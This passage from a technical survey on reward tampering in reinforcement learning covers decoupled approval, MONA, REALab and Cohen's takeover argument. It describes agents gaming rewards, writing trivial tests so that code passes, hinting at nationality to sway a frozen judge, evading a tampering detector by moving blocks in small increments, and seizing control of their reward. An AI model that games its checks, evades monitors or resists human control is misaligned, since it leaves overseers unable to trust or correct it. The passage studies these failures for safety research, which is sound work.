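Proposition 7 concerns the *expected* update, and large corruption can make actual updates very different. Suppose tampering adds a million to every score, which still satisfies the assumption. Let $p = 0.3$ and let the policy have one parameter, with

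$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta}}$$

The gradient is then $1-p = 0.7$ for a query about tampering and $-p = -0.3$ for one about honest behavior. These average to zero, since $0.3 \times 0.7 - 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0$.

With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step on which the agent tampers changes $\theta$ by about +7,000 if the queried action is tampering and about −3,000 if it is the honest action. After either change, the policy is effectively fixed, because the gradient for the action it now always chooses is practically zero. The agent therefore has a 30% chance of always tampering from then on, even though the corruption adds nothing to the expected update.

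A designer can prevent this by clipping every score to the range from −1 to 1 before using it. The million-point bonus then has the same effect as replacing the score with a constant 1. Clipping also helps when the bonus reaches only queries about tampering, because the scores for those queries average at most $2p - 1$, which is below 1 unless the agent always tampers. Clipping doesn't help with an exact sign reversal, since +1 and −1 are both within the range. The clipping program must also work correctly and run after the fault has altered the scores.

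### Faults outside the feedback

The learner has to store its query until the score arrives, typically in a buffer. Suppose tampering overwrites this buffer with "tampering" after the supervisor has scored the original query. The learner then credits tampering with a score that may have been for an honest action. If the scores are otherwise correct, the expected update still reduces tampering, but only half as strongly as before. If tampering also adds 10 to every score, the expected update favours tampering at every $p$, because the bonus now always goes to tampering. In this example, training reinforces tampering only when both faults are present.

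The independence of the two draws depends on a random-number generator. Suppose a fault makes it draw a query identical to the action a fraction $r$ of the time. With the general 10-point bonus, the honest action's lead falls from 2 to $2 - 10r$, so the guarantee fails if more than one draw in five is a repeat.

The theorem covers tampering that alters feedback, but not tampering that alters the learning rule or policy. Suppose each act of tampering also disturbs the memory cell that stores $\theta$, which raises $\theta$ by 0.1. At $p = 0.5$ and a learning rate of 0.01, correct feedback lowers $\theta$ by an average of 0.005 per step, while the disturbance raises it by an average of 0.05. Tampering therefore becomes more common even though every score is correct and every query is independent.

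### A weaker assumption

Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption about corruption "too strong to hold in many real-world settings". It fails if some actions are *self-aggrandizing*, meaning that they raise the feedback specifically for queries about themselves, as in the second row of the table. A robot might do this without touching any hardware, by persuading its supervisor that editing the scoring program is a good idea.

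They suspect that a guarantee may hold under much weaker conditions, as long as the agent has a sufficiently small chance of choosing a self-aggrandizing action at each step, but they leave the proof to future work. Decoupling still reduced tampering in REALab, where the assumption also fails. The example supports their conjecture, since tampering dies out in expectation if its probability starts below 0.2.

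This depends on how long the corruption lasts. The table assumes that each act of tampering affects only one score. If the damage persists, what matters is the share of steps on which it is present, which can be much larger than $p$. Suppose the robot tampers on one step in a hundred and each fault lasts 30 steps before somebody repairs it. The fault is then present on

$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 26\%$$

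of steps. Queries about tampering average about 1.6, compared with 1 for honest queries, and training reinforces an action that the robot takes only 1% of the time. A small chance of tampering at each step is therefore not enough if repairs are slow. By contrast, a lasting bonus that is the same for all queries does no harm to the expected update.

The method also needs accurate approval, which may be harder to give when the supervisor never sees the result of the queried action. Uesato and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't show how a trained agent generalizes, so an agent might still tamper in situations unlike those in its training.

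### Independence can fail over time

Uesato and colleagues found a subtler problem in a version of their method based on Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. In their test, which is close to the example above, the desired action has an approval of 1, the corrupting action has an approval of 0, and taking the corrupting action adds 10 to whatever score is returned.

At each step, the agent draws its action and its query independently, but both draws depend on the policy, which changes during training. The policy is therefore a *confounder*, a common cause of both. When it favours the corrupting action, the agent both takes that action and asks about it more often. Over the whole of training, queries about the corrupting action thus coincide with inflated scores more often than they would by chance, which raises the action's estimated value.

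The remedy is to make larger updates for queries the agent was unlikely to draw, which cancels the effect of asking about some actions more often than others. With this correction, the agent favoured the desired action more than four-fifths of the time in 98% of 100 runs with random starting values, compared with 15% without the correction and 0% under ordinary approval learning.

This matters for physical systems because changing how the program weights its updates was enough to undo the protection, even though the feedback was additive and query-independent throughout and the draws were properly random.

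### Limiting how far ahead the agent plans

An agent can also tamper in stages, for instance by crossing the room to reach the scoring computer and then editing the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward the walk because it leads to a high score later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove this incentive. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and it trains the agent to maximize

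$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent gets no credit for rewards that arrive later. It can still learn long plans, but only when the overseer thinks each step is useful.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show that the agent has an incentive to control the state its action leads to, the immediate reward and the approval, but not later states or rewards. The agent therefore still has an incentive to manipulate the approval, for example by convincing a human rater that a bad action will turn out well. MONA removes the robot's reason to cross the room in order to tamper. But if the robot's normal route passes the computer, and one action both edits the program and inflates the current reward, the robot still gets a higher reward for taking that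 action.

One test of sensor tampering uses a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole in one corner and a camera watching the hole. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole, where the camera sees it and ends the episode. The agent receives 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. If it first pushes a box into the camera's line of sight, it can put both boxes in the hole. If, for illustration, the intended route takes 6 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 15, they earn 0.94 and 1.85, so an agent that plans to the end of the episode blocks the camera.

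The team set the approval to each position's calculated value for an agent that behaves as intended. A MONA agent that looked only one step ahead didn't learn to block the camera, while agents with longer horizons did. With noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise some horizons gave good performance without tampering. MONA also worked with a neural-network policy, and it trained the tampering out of a policy that began by always blocking the camera.

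In another experiment, the agent, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote part of its own reward process by first writing test cases for a programming problem and then writing code that had to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the agent earned a lower observed reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests, because it was no longer rewarded in the first step for making the second one easy.

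The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this with a task in which an agent summarizes a loan application without mentioning nationality, then makes a decision from the summary. In their data, nationality always predicted the correct answer. When they based approval of a summary on the decisions a separate, frozen model made from it, the agent learned to hint at nationality through a more positive or negative tone. It was influencing the frozen model, which had become part of the reward process. The team describes this arrangement as conceptually related to decoupled approval, since the agent's own future actions don't determine its feedback.

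MONA gives up some performance for this protection. An overseer can't approve a brilliant move without seeing why it helps, so the agent may never learn it. MONA also doesn't guarantee that the agent won't tamper in several steps, because it may complete the early ones by accident. Suppose a coat falls over the camera in the grid, and the agent has already put one box in the hole and is one push away from dropping in the second. That push earns an immediate reward of 1, so the agent makes it.

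In the sensor test, the agent could block the camera but couldn't alter the approval values, the stored rewards or the length of its own planning horizon. MONA is equivalent to setting the discount factor to 0, and a program may store this horizon setting as a single number in memory. A fault that changed the number to 0.99 would restore the incentive to block the camera without altering any feedback.

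## REALab: a reward stored in movable blocks

In MONA's camera grid, computed rewards reached the learner unaltered. REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar and colleagues had built earlier, doesn't guarantee this, because the learner's feedback passes through physical objects that the agent can push, carry or throw.

### Two blocks and a distance

These objects are called *registers*. The main experiments use a register made of two blocks, a base and an offset, and the distance between them represents the stored number. A *feedback provider* stands in for the supervisor. At each step it computes a reward or an approval score and places the offset block to record it. The learner then receives the current distance between the blocks. REALab also has *meters*, which measure things in the world that a feedback rule may need.

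To write a number, the provider moves only the offset block, placing it where it would belong if the base had never moved. Suppose the base is at position 0 and the agent eats an apple worth 1, so the provider puts the offset block at 1. If the agent pushes the offset block to 31, the learner reads 31, but the provider corrects the error at the next step by putting the block back where it should be. If the agent instead pushes the base to −30, the learner reads 31 for this apple and the next, and 30 for every step without an apple. Uesato and colleagues report that tampering with the offset block corrupts one reading, while tampering with the base corrupts all later ones.

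A displaced base adds the same amount to every score, and decoupled approval can tolerate that kind of corruption. But the agent's query also passes through a register. If a displaced block changes a query about action 2 into one about action 5, the provider scores action 5 and the learner credits that score to action 2. This error varies from query to query, which violates the theorem's assumption.

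The harm also depends on what the number represents. In some runs, the learner imitated a demonstrator, and the register held the number of the action the demonstrator would take. A shift of 2 turns action 3 into action 5, which may be a completely different movement. Random actions often displaced a block for a whole episode, which reduced one imitation method's return to about half its usual level and another's to about a quarter.

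In the example above, the designer's function returned 1 but the learner received 31. The agent was maximizing the number the learner received, not the designer's function. People sometimes excuse a misbehaving agent by saying that it maximized the reward function it was given. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues wrote that this "typically assumes the wrong framing" when they shared drafts of their two papers on the forum LessWrong.

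### Apples behind a door

In the *Unlock Door* task, the agent sees the world in first person and collects apples within a time limit. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple, worth 10, is behind a door that unlocks when the agent stands on a sensor. Eating the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

Uesato and colleagues compared several learners. The standard learner maximizes the long-term sum of the rewards it reads from the register. The *non-embedded* learner receives the true rewards directly and serves as a reference. The approval learners are myopic and receive a score for each action they take, while their decoupled versions are scored on a separately drawn action, called the query. The approval scores come from the non-embedded learner's value network, which estimates how much better an action is than the average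 one. This simulated supervisor is not designed to penalize tampering.

An episode counts as tampering if the provider's output and the register's reading ever differ by more than 10. The return includes only true reward.

| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Non-embedded reference | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
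| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled Q-learning without the correction for query frequency | 19% | 10.2 |

The standard learner did almost none of the task. Its average true return was worth one small apple, while the returns it observed were roughly 300 times the scale of the non-embedded learner's.

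The non-embedded learner had nothing to gain from moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes. This is roughly how often an agent seeking only apples bumps into a register by accident. Decoupled policy gradient had the same rate, as one would expect of an agent with no incentive to tamper with the blocks or to avoid disturbing them.

Approval learning produced much of the improvement over standard learning even without decoupling. The approval agents were myopic, so they did not seek out registers. They tampered when a register lay on their way to the apples, for instance by picking it up and throwing it, and then went on with the task. Decoupling removed much of this remaining tampering. Comparing each approval learner with its decoupled version is the cleanest test of decoupling, since only the choice of query differs.

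Each result is an average over two training runs with different random seeds, and Uesato and colleagues evaluated each policy over 5,000 episodes. This is enough to estimate a policy's tampering rate to within about 1.5 percentage points, but two runs give little evidence of how often training might produce an unusual policy. Tampering rates varied by less than 3% between seeds for most learners, so the drop from 18% to 6% looks real. Returns varied by up to 1, so the difference between 13.4 and 13.7 looks like noise. The standard learner's tampering rate varied by 20% across three seeds, which the team attributes to the enormous observed returns destabilizing training.

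Decoupling mattered less in a second task, *Seek-Avoid*, where agents collect good objects and avoid bad ones. The standard learner tampered in 68% of episodes, while every approval learner, decoupled or not, tampered in 1% to 3%. The team had trained the simulated supervisor to avoid tampering by giving it access to both the true and the observed reward. A supervisor without that training often disturbed the blocks, and so did the agents that learned from it. Decoupling can keep corruption from changing what the agent learns, but the agent will still learn to disturb the blocks if the supervisor approves of actions that do so.

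### Getting past a detector

The team also tried to penalize tampering directly. They trained a neural network to recognize it, using labelled episodes from standard and non-embedded agents. They then subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to the predicted probability of tampering. Since the agent read this reduced reward from the same blocks, it could have offset the penalty by pushing the blocks further. The team therefore ended the episode whenever the predicted probability exceeded one half.

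The detector seemed to work very well beforehand. On a standard agent that was not used to train it, it caught every episode with tampering and ended 98% of all episodes early. It never interrupted the non-embedded agent. When the team added the detector to that agent's training, accidental disturbances fell from 6% of episodes to 2%, with little loss of return.

A standard learner trained against the detector still ended up tampering in 84% of episodes, with a mean true return of 1.2. It avoided triggering the detector in 46% of episodes, and in the other 38% the detector ended the episode early. Standard agents trained without the detector moved one block into place, but this one spun back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It learned this more slowly than the other agents learned simple tampering.

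Nothing in the simulated world could alter the detector. The agents used to train and check it had no reason to hide. Training against the detector then favoured whatever movements it misjudged, much as the four-legged robot's training exposed errors in a frozen reward model.

Uesato and colleagues suggest that a designer could also use a detector to decide whether to deploy a trained agent. In these experiments, this would have caught the agents whose tampering the detector could still recognize. They warn of a harder case, in which an agent learns to evade a detector that caught its tampering earlier in training. The designer would see the detections stop and might conclude that the tampering had stopped too.

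### What the blocks leave out

REALab puts only part of the reward process where the agent can reach it.

| Part | How REALab implements it | Can the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback register | Two blocks in the world | Yes |
| Query register | Physical objects in the world | Yes |
| Meters | Code that reads the true state of the simulation | No |
| Feedback rule | Ordinary code | No |
| Learner's network, random draws and updates | Programs outside the world | Only through what it learns |

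Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are only partially embedded. In the paperclip machine of *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, the agent could make the sensor send higher numbers or modify the computer so that higher numbers appear directly in its input registers. REALab puts such a register in the room with the agent, but not the rest of the computer.

We can call this an *embedded channel*, because the agent can alter numbers as they pass between the supervisor and the learner. Throwing a feedback block, for example, changes the reward only after the function has returned it. With an *embedded computation*, the agent could also alter the machinery that produces those numbers or learns from them.

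The measure of tampering depends on this boundary too. Suppose a third block's position set the value of a small apple, and the agent pushed it until each apple was worth 50. The provider would return 50 and the register would read 50, so the difference would be zero and the episode would count as free of tampering. To catch the change, an experimenter would have to compare the register with a second copy of the rule that the agent could not reach. That is easy to arrange in a simulation, but in a real machine the second copy would also be hardware, which the agent might be able to alter.

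The threshold of 10 also misses smaller tampering within the channel itself. A base block displaced by 9 would add 9 points to every reading, far more than the agent could earn from small apples, without the episode counting as tampering. An agent relying on that bonus would probably collect few apples and so have a low true return. Decoupled policy gradient's true return of 13.7 is therefore better evidence against tampering than its tampering rate alone.

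Kumar and colleagues intend REALab as a unit test for tampering incentives, like the software tests that check one small component in isolation. A learning method that fails will corrupt a simple channel when it can, so its designer has reason to distrust it elsewhere. A method that passes has avoided one known failure. The decoupled learners passed, but their feedback rule always gave the right output for its inputs, and their update always did what the code specified. The experiment didn't test what they would do if moving a block could change their learning rate or make the query a copy of the action.

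On LessWrong, one commenter liked putting feedback inside the world but was nervous about relying on "a handwritten model of what reliable feedback is". The concern applies to REALab because its designers chose which objects would carry feedback and how those objects could fail. A learner that copes with sliding blocks may not cope with a fault the designers didn't include.

### Worlds that embed more

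REALab lets designers embed more of the reward process in the simulated world. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier system, Botworld, whose robots run on programs stored inside their simulated world. The rocks-and-diamonds grid exposes a different part of the reward process by representing the reward function's parameters as tiles, but the program that reads them always works.

Unlike REALab's meters, the camera grid of Farquhar and colleagues exposes a sensor. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, analysed the data released with that experiment and found that the ordinary learner ended up exploiting the camera in 91.5% of episodes, compared with none for a MONA learner with exact approval. Heath then replaced exact approval with two trained classifiers, one estimating the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of cheating, and used the difference between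 the two probabilities as the approval score.

The best of these learners never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. Heath attributes the poor performance to too little training, since the runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps and the original experiment's lasted about a million. The absence of cheating is weak evidence, because an agent that rarely gets one box into the hole will rarely get two in. The approval in this test was also wrong only where the classifiers had learned badly, and the agent had no way to alter the classifiers.

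*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) describes a language-model test that exposes more of the reward computation to tampering. The model can edit both the reward function file and the small program that checks that file for changes.

Embedding the learner itself requires an environment that can carry out the learner's computation. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) defines such an environment, whose dynamics can simulate any algorithm, and places the agent inside it. The agent's inputs, outputs and adjustable parameters are all parts of the environment's state. The paper studies how finite memory limits what an agent can do, not tampering. But a tampering experiment in such an environment could include events that REALab cannot represent, such as an action that overwrites the agent's own parameters.

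## Agents that model the reward machinery as part of the world

REALab's learners found the blocks by trial and error, without needing to know what they were for. A more capable agent might model the device that delivers its reward and predict what would happen if it interfered. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that under certain assumptions such an agent would interfere, even if the designer could measure success perfectly.

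### Two explanations for the same rewards

"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" describes a thought experiment in which the designer has a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a fraction between 0 and 1 of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two ways the agent could explain its past rewards. Its reward is the number on the box in the *distal model* and the number the camera sees in the *proximal model*. Both models fit every past reward exactly, as long as nothing has ever come between the box and the camera.

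The agent can test the two models by holding a card with a different number in front of the lens. The reward will match the card because the agent's program receives whatever the camera captures. This result refutes the distal model, but the test could not have refuted the proximal one. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent may decide that the act of sending the reward is what satisfied its designers, and that no observation can show otherwise.

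The same applies further along the chain. If the agent altered the signal in the wire behind the camera, it would find that its reward depends on that signal and not on what reaches the lens.

The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives an example without a magic box. An agent that gets reward when its camera detects a smile might glue a photograph of a smiling person onto the camera.

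### From a test to a takeover

Cohen lists six assumptions behind the prediction that this would end badly:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it pays for information that is worth having.
3. It does not start out regarding the distal model as vastly more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Testing the models costs little.
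5. If the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, some plan for gaining lasting control of its reward probably exists.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent in any game it can win.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent would hold up the card. It then has a reason to keep a card showing 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible, and to stop anyone from removing it. There is always another precaution to take, because raising the chance of full reward from 0.999999 to 0.9999999 still increases the expected total. The agent would therefore spend energy even on guarding against a comet that might hit the camera. People need some of that energy to grow food, and the last two assumptions imply that the agent could take it from them.

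Cohen doubts that a moderately capable agent would cause a smaller version of this disaster. If people can still switch the agent off, alarming behaviour would reduce its future reward.

### How long a horizon makes the test worthwhile

The can robot shows how the assumptions about plausibility and cost interact. Suppose it averages 0.6 points per step by collecting cans. It wonders whether its reward comes from cans or from pulses sent by the bin sensor, and gives the second explanation probability $q$. It can find out by waggling its gripper in front of the sensor for one step, which earns 1 if pulses are what count and 0 otherwise. If waggling works, the robot can do it for all of its $n$ steps. The test is worthwhile when

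$$qn + (1-q) \times 0.6(n-1) > 0.6n$$

which simplifies to

$$q > \frac{3}{2n+3}$$

With five steps left, the robot should run the test only if $q$ is above 23%, but with 1,000 steps left, 0.15% is enough. Even if the robot considered the distal model a billion times more likely, the test would be worthwhile with about 1.5 billion steps left, or 48 years at one step per second. So a bias towards the distal model protects an agent only if its horizon is short enough.

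Cohen thinks a chess program would never run such a test. A model in which the program plays chess is far simpler than one in which it sits on a planet where a computer simulates the game, and it is hard to see which pawn moves could distinguish the two models.

He also regards short horizons as a promising safeguard, but a machine needs some way to measure its horizon. An agent that maximizes reward until a clock signals the end of the hour may gain by breaking the clock. The designer then has to ask how quickly the agent could break it, instead of how quickly the agent could take over the world.

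Cohen has also proposed sealing the agent in a room with the human operator who rewards it. The agent maximizes only the rewards it receives before the door opens, and a detector ends the episode early if information might be leaking out. This aims to make the takeover plan impossible, so its safety depends on the walls and the detector working. Another of his designs is a pessimistic learner that scores each plan by the lowest value any of its plausible models predicts. At least one of those models should predict a poor result for a plan as new as covering the camera.

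### Where the other designs depart from the argument

A current-reward-function optimizer uses a function it already has, rather than inferring its goal from the rewards it receives, so it can learn nothing from the card about what to maximize. This amounts to an unlimited bias towards one model, which the designer's function determines. If the function counts cans in the robot's model of the office, the robot keeps to the distal model. If the function adds up sensor pulses, the designer has built in the proximal model, and the robot will waggle its gripper without needing an experiment.

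Nobody knows how to write the first kind of function for a goal like making the world better. Cohen asks where the words "make the world better" would go in a program that selects actions. He has seen no convincing proposal, though he doesn't claim that writing one is impossible.

A designer could instead train a reward model on past rewards and freeze it, as Opryshko and colleagues did. But those rewards fit both explanations, so the designer can't tell from them which one the network has learned. A network that had learned to read digits in a camera image would give the card the maximum reward.

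Decoupled feedback has the same ambiguity. A robot that asks in the kitchen what showering is worth could aim to do what is truly valuable or whatever its incoming reports rate highly. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues assumed the first aim in their 2017 paper, where the agent treats reports only as evidence about a true reward. A planner that maximized the reports themselves would have a reason to corrupt enough of them to win the vote, and only the limit on how many states can be corrupt would stop it.

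Decoupled *approval* is myopic. The learner gets no credit for later scores, so it gains nothing by running the test with the card to find out how to inflate them.

Cohen's argument also assumes a protected component: the program that compares plans keeps working correctly, even if the agent's world model includes the camera, the wire and the memory cell that holds the reward. An interviewer asks why the agent wouldn't just rewrite its own code, which sounds easier than taking over the world. Cohen replies that filling the memory cell with the maximum value would help the agent only if nobody could reset it later, so the agent would still have to stop people from doing so.

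That answers the question about motive. But the prediction that the agent will competently guard its reward for a million years is less certain if a fault can make the planner choose the wrong plan, as the memory tile did. Cohen and colleagues place the reward computation inside the world the agent models. They make a prediction about a class of agents and discuss designs that might avoid it.

### Whether training by reward produces an agent that seeks reward

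Cohen's agent chooses actions by predicting their rewards. In many trained systems, reward is only used to train a policy, which may never predict reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that such a policy will usually pursue something other than reward. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. His essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't learn to predict the environment.

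Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Thoughts about the button played no part, so training doesn't strengthen them. Turner asks why anyone would expect the robot to become focused on reward any more than on blue walls, if the room has them. Selecting for high reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it.

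A robot that has come to care about putting trash away would even have a reason to avoid the button. The robot could foresee that pressing the button would reinforce pressing and lead it to put away less trash. A Gödel machine rejects bogus utility functions for the same reason, but a programmer wrote its rule, whereas Turner expects the robot's reasoning to emerge from training. In a footnote, his colleague Quintin Pope says the robot might still take control of the button to stop people from changing its values.

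Textbook theorems show that, under certain conditions, some algorithms converge to the policy that earns the most reward. Turner replies that these conditions fail in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

A small calculation shows how much depends on exploration. Suppose putting trash away earns 1 and pressing the button earns 10, and the robot presses with probability $p$. With the one-parameter policy from the discussion of decoupled approval and a learning rate of 0.01, the average change in $\theta$ per episode is

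$$0.01 \times (10-1) \times p(1-p) = 0.09\,p(1-p)$$

If the robot starts by pressing the button in one of every hundred episodes and training follows this average, it will press half the time after about 1,200 episodes. If it starts at one in a million, it needs about 11 million episodes, and if it never presses, it never receives the 10 points. Turner therefore advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can foresee what pressing would do.

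REALab puts the registers within the agent's reach from the start. The standard learner's behaviour there comes close to meeting Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, which doesn't require the agent to represent reward internally.

In *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, Gao (2022) distinguishes several behaviours that people call wireheading, such as gaming the reward function and tampering with its inputs. Gao adds that the reward function is not necessarily the policy's final goal, so tampering with the reward function is different from changing that goal.

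The proofs about tampering mostly describe the best possible policy for an objective, but a trained policy may fall short of that optimum or pursue something else. Suppose a robot trained to collect cans has finished training, and somebody edits its scoring program to give 1,000 points for standing still. The robot keeps collecting cans because its policy never reads the program, so the edit affects its behaviour only if training resumes.

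### Cohen's answer and the recent evidence

In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 rounds of each. It can't know in advance what counts as success, so it has to work this out from something it observes, such as the score. The agent treats that observation as information about its goal, whether or not anyone calls it "reward". The observation has to be physical, so the agent could interfere with it.

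Cohen accepts that a narrowly trained program may just have the goal of winning at chess, which he would describe as an enormous bias towards the distal model. He and Turner therefore agree about narrow systems but differ about general ones, which have to learn new goals as they go. Turner allows that a broad curriculum might encourage thoughts about reward, since tasks as different as mazes and sonnets may have little else in common. He restricts his argument to model-free training, but a network trained this way on many tasks may still learn to model its surroundings and plan.

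They also disagree about evolution. Turner points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly pursue other things. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and works only through lives actually lived, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training program with a model of the world, by contrast, can simulate such situations in advance and correct a policy that handles them badly.

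The experiments of 2025 and 2026 support parts of both accounts. In the work of Farquhar and colleagues, the language model that wrote the same trivial sorting test ten times needed no concept of reward, because training had strengthened a habit that earned reward. The same may be true of models that write expected test answers directly into their code. But in the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents cheated more often when they could see the checking functions, which suggests that some edits drew on knowledge of how the system scored them.

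Opryshko and colleagues' frozen reward model had learned to score rocks and diamonds before the switch was available, which supports Turner's advice about the button. In that case, however, a program enforced the old values throughout training.

None of these experiments cleanly distinguishes a policy that pursues reward from one that repeats whatever earned it. A researcher could distinguish them by training a robot where it cannot affect the scoring device, turning off learning, and then putting the device within reach and showing the robot how it works. A reward optimizer would go to the device even though it had never been rewarded for doing so.

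Even if Turner is right about motives, a corrupted reward can still do harm, because training strengthens any action for which a faulty register records too much reward, as in the memory tile example.

### AIXI with parts it can reach

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power, maximizes reward by definition. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but he doubts that real systems resemble AIXI.

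AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards. It gives a program $q$ of length $l(q)$ bits the weight

$$2^{-l(q)}$$

and discards programs that contradict what it has seen. A program 30 bits longer than another starts with about a billionth of its weight. If describing the bin sensor took 30 extra bits, this would produce the billionfold bias in the can-robot example.

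The original AIXI stands outside its environment, and nothing in that environment can overwrite its policy. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) moves parts of the agent into the environment one by one. Its causal graphs show which parts the agent could have a motive to alter, depending on what the reward function takes as input.

| Part the agent could alter | Reward computed from the state of the world | Reward computed from observations | Reward computed from beliefs |
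|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward function | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Observation signal | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rule that turns states into observations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stored belief | Not in the graph | Not in the graph | Yes |
| Rule for updating beliefs | Not in the graph | Not in the graph | Yes |

"No" here means that the agent has no reason to falsify its observations. It may still have reason to seek clearer ones, because they guide its actions. Majha and colleagues leave open whether an agent that updates its beliefs perfectly would edit a stored belief. In the example of the swapped belief cells, the answer depended on how the robot predicted its own future beliefs.

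They tested the first four kinds of tampering in AIXIjs, a JavaScript simulator that approximates AIXI with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates an action's value by simulating many possible futures. The agent moves around a grid between 7 and 20 tiles wide, looking for a tile that dispenses reward with a certain probability. It receives a small penalty for moving and a larger one for hitting a wall.

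The agent can tamper by stepping on a blue tile. In the version that came with the simulator, this replaces every later reward with the largest whole number the program handles safely, about $10^{16}$. In the new versions, the tile makes the reward function return the maximum for every state, replaces all incoming observations with pictures of gold, or changes the observation rule so that every location appears to contain gold.

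Agents with a long enough planning horizon consistently took the opportunity, but others sometimes missed it. If the blue tile is eight steps away, for instance, an agent that plans five steps ahead won't predict any benefit from approaching it. The agents knew the layout from the start, except for the dispenser's location, so the runs are better evidence about planning than about whether an agent would discover how its reward works.

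Part of the reward computation is inside the simulated world because the blue tile can replace the function or its output. The tree search is outside that world, so no tile can change how many futures the agent simulates or corrupt a value while the agent compares plans.

Majha and colleagues call an agent *dualistic* if its actions can affect only the state of the world, and *partially embedded* if they can also affect, for example, its observations or rewards. They define a partially embedded agent as *wirehead-vulnerable* if its set of possible policies differs from the dualistic agent's in every environment that allows both kinds of agent. It is *strongly* wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets have no policy in common.

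This doesn't show how to build a safer agent, and Majha and colleagues don't know how to tell the two classes apart reliably. The definition also covers some welcome behaviour. When a robot cleans its own lens, it changes how states produce observations, so the cleaning counts as wireheading even if the robot does it to find more cans. Majha and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may wrongly include cases where an agent corrects a human mistake.

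### An agent made from the world's own bits

Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) removes the agent's remaining protection. In its most extreme model, as summarized in Wyeth and Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. The rules that govern the rest of the environment also run the agent's program and can alter it.

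The model defines the best agent from the designer's point of view. In simplified notation,

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi_l} \mathbb{E}_\rho[u \mid \pi]$$

Here $\Pi_l$ is the set of all strings of up to $l$ bits that the designer could write at the start, $\rho$ gives the probabilities of what the environment then does, and $u$ is the utility of the resulting history. The designer has no control over the bits after the start.

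Comparing expected utility accounts for hardware faults without a special term. Suppose one version of the can robot collects 100 cans but has a 2% chance of memory damage that leads to a loss of 500. Its expected utility is 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 500 = 88. A second version keeps backup copies, which reduce its collection to 95 cans but make damage extremely rare, so its expected utility is higher. The comparison doesn't require either robot to have any knowledge of memory faults.

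The utility function $u$ cannot be corrupted because it scores the history from outside, and no machine in the modelled world has to calculate it. The model doesn't require the chosen bits to include a reward program. If they do, that program is as vulnerable as everything else on the tape, but damage to it leaves $u$ unchanged.

The formula defines what a good embedded agent would be, but it doesn't give the designer a way to find the bits. There are about $10^{301}$ strings of 1,000 bits, and comparing even two of them requires the correct $\rho$. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

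### Predicting one's own actions

Wyeth and Hutter study a smaller change to AIXI. The original agent treats its actions as outside inputs and predicts only what the environment returns. *Joint AIXI* uses a single set of programs to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts (observations and rewards), so it models its own behaviour as following from the laws of its world.

As a result, the agent's choice counts as evidence about which world it is in. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In a good world, the robot waits 90% of the time and earns 0.8 on average. In a bad one, it waits 10% of the time and earns 0.2. In neither world does waiting affect the reward. Joint AIXI nevertheless calculates that if it waits, it is probably in the good world, and it expects

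$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

compared with 0.26 if it searches. The original AIXI expects 0.5 either way. Philosophers call joint AIXI's way of choosing *evidential* decision theory.

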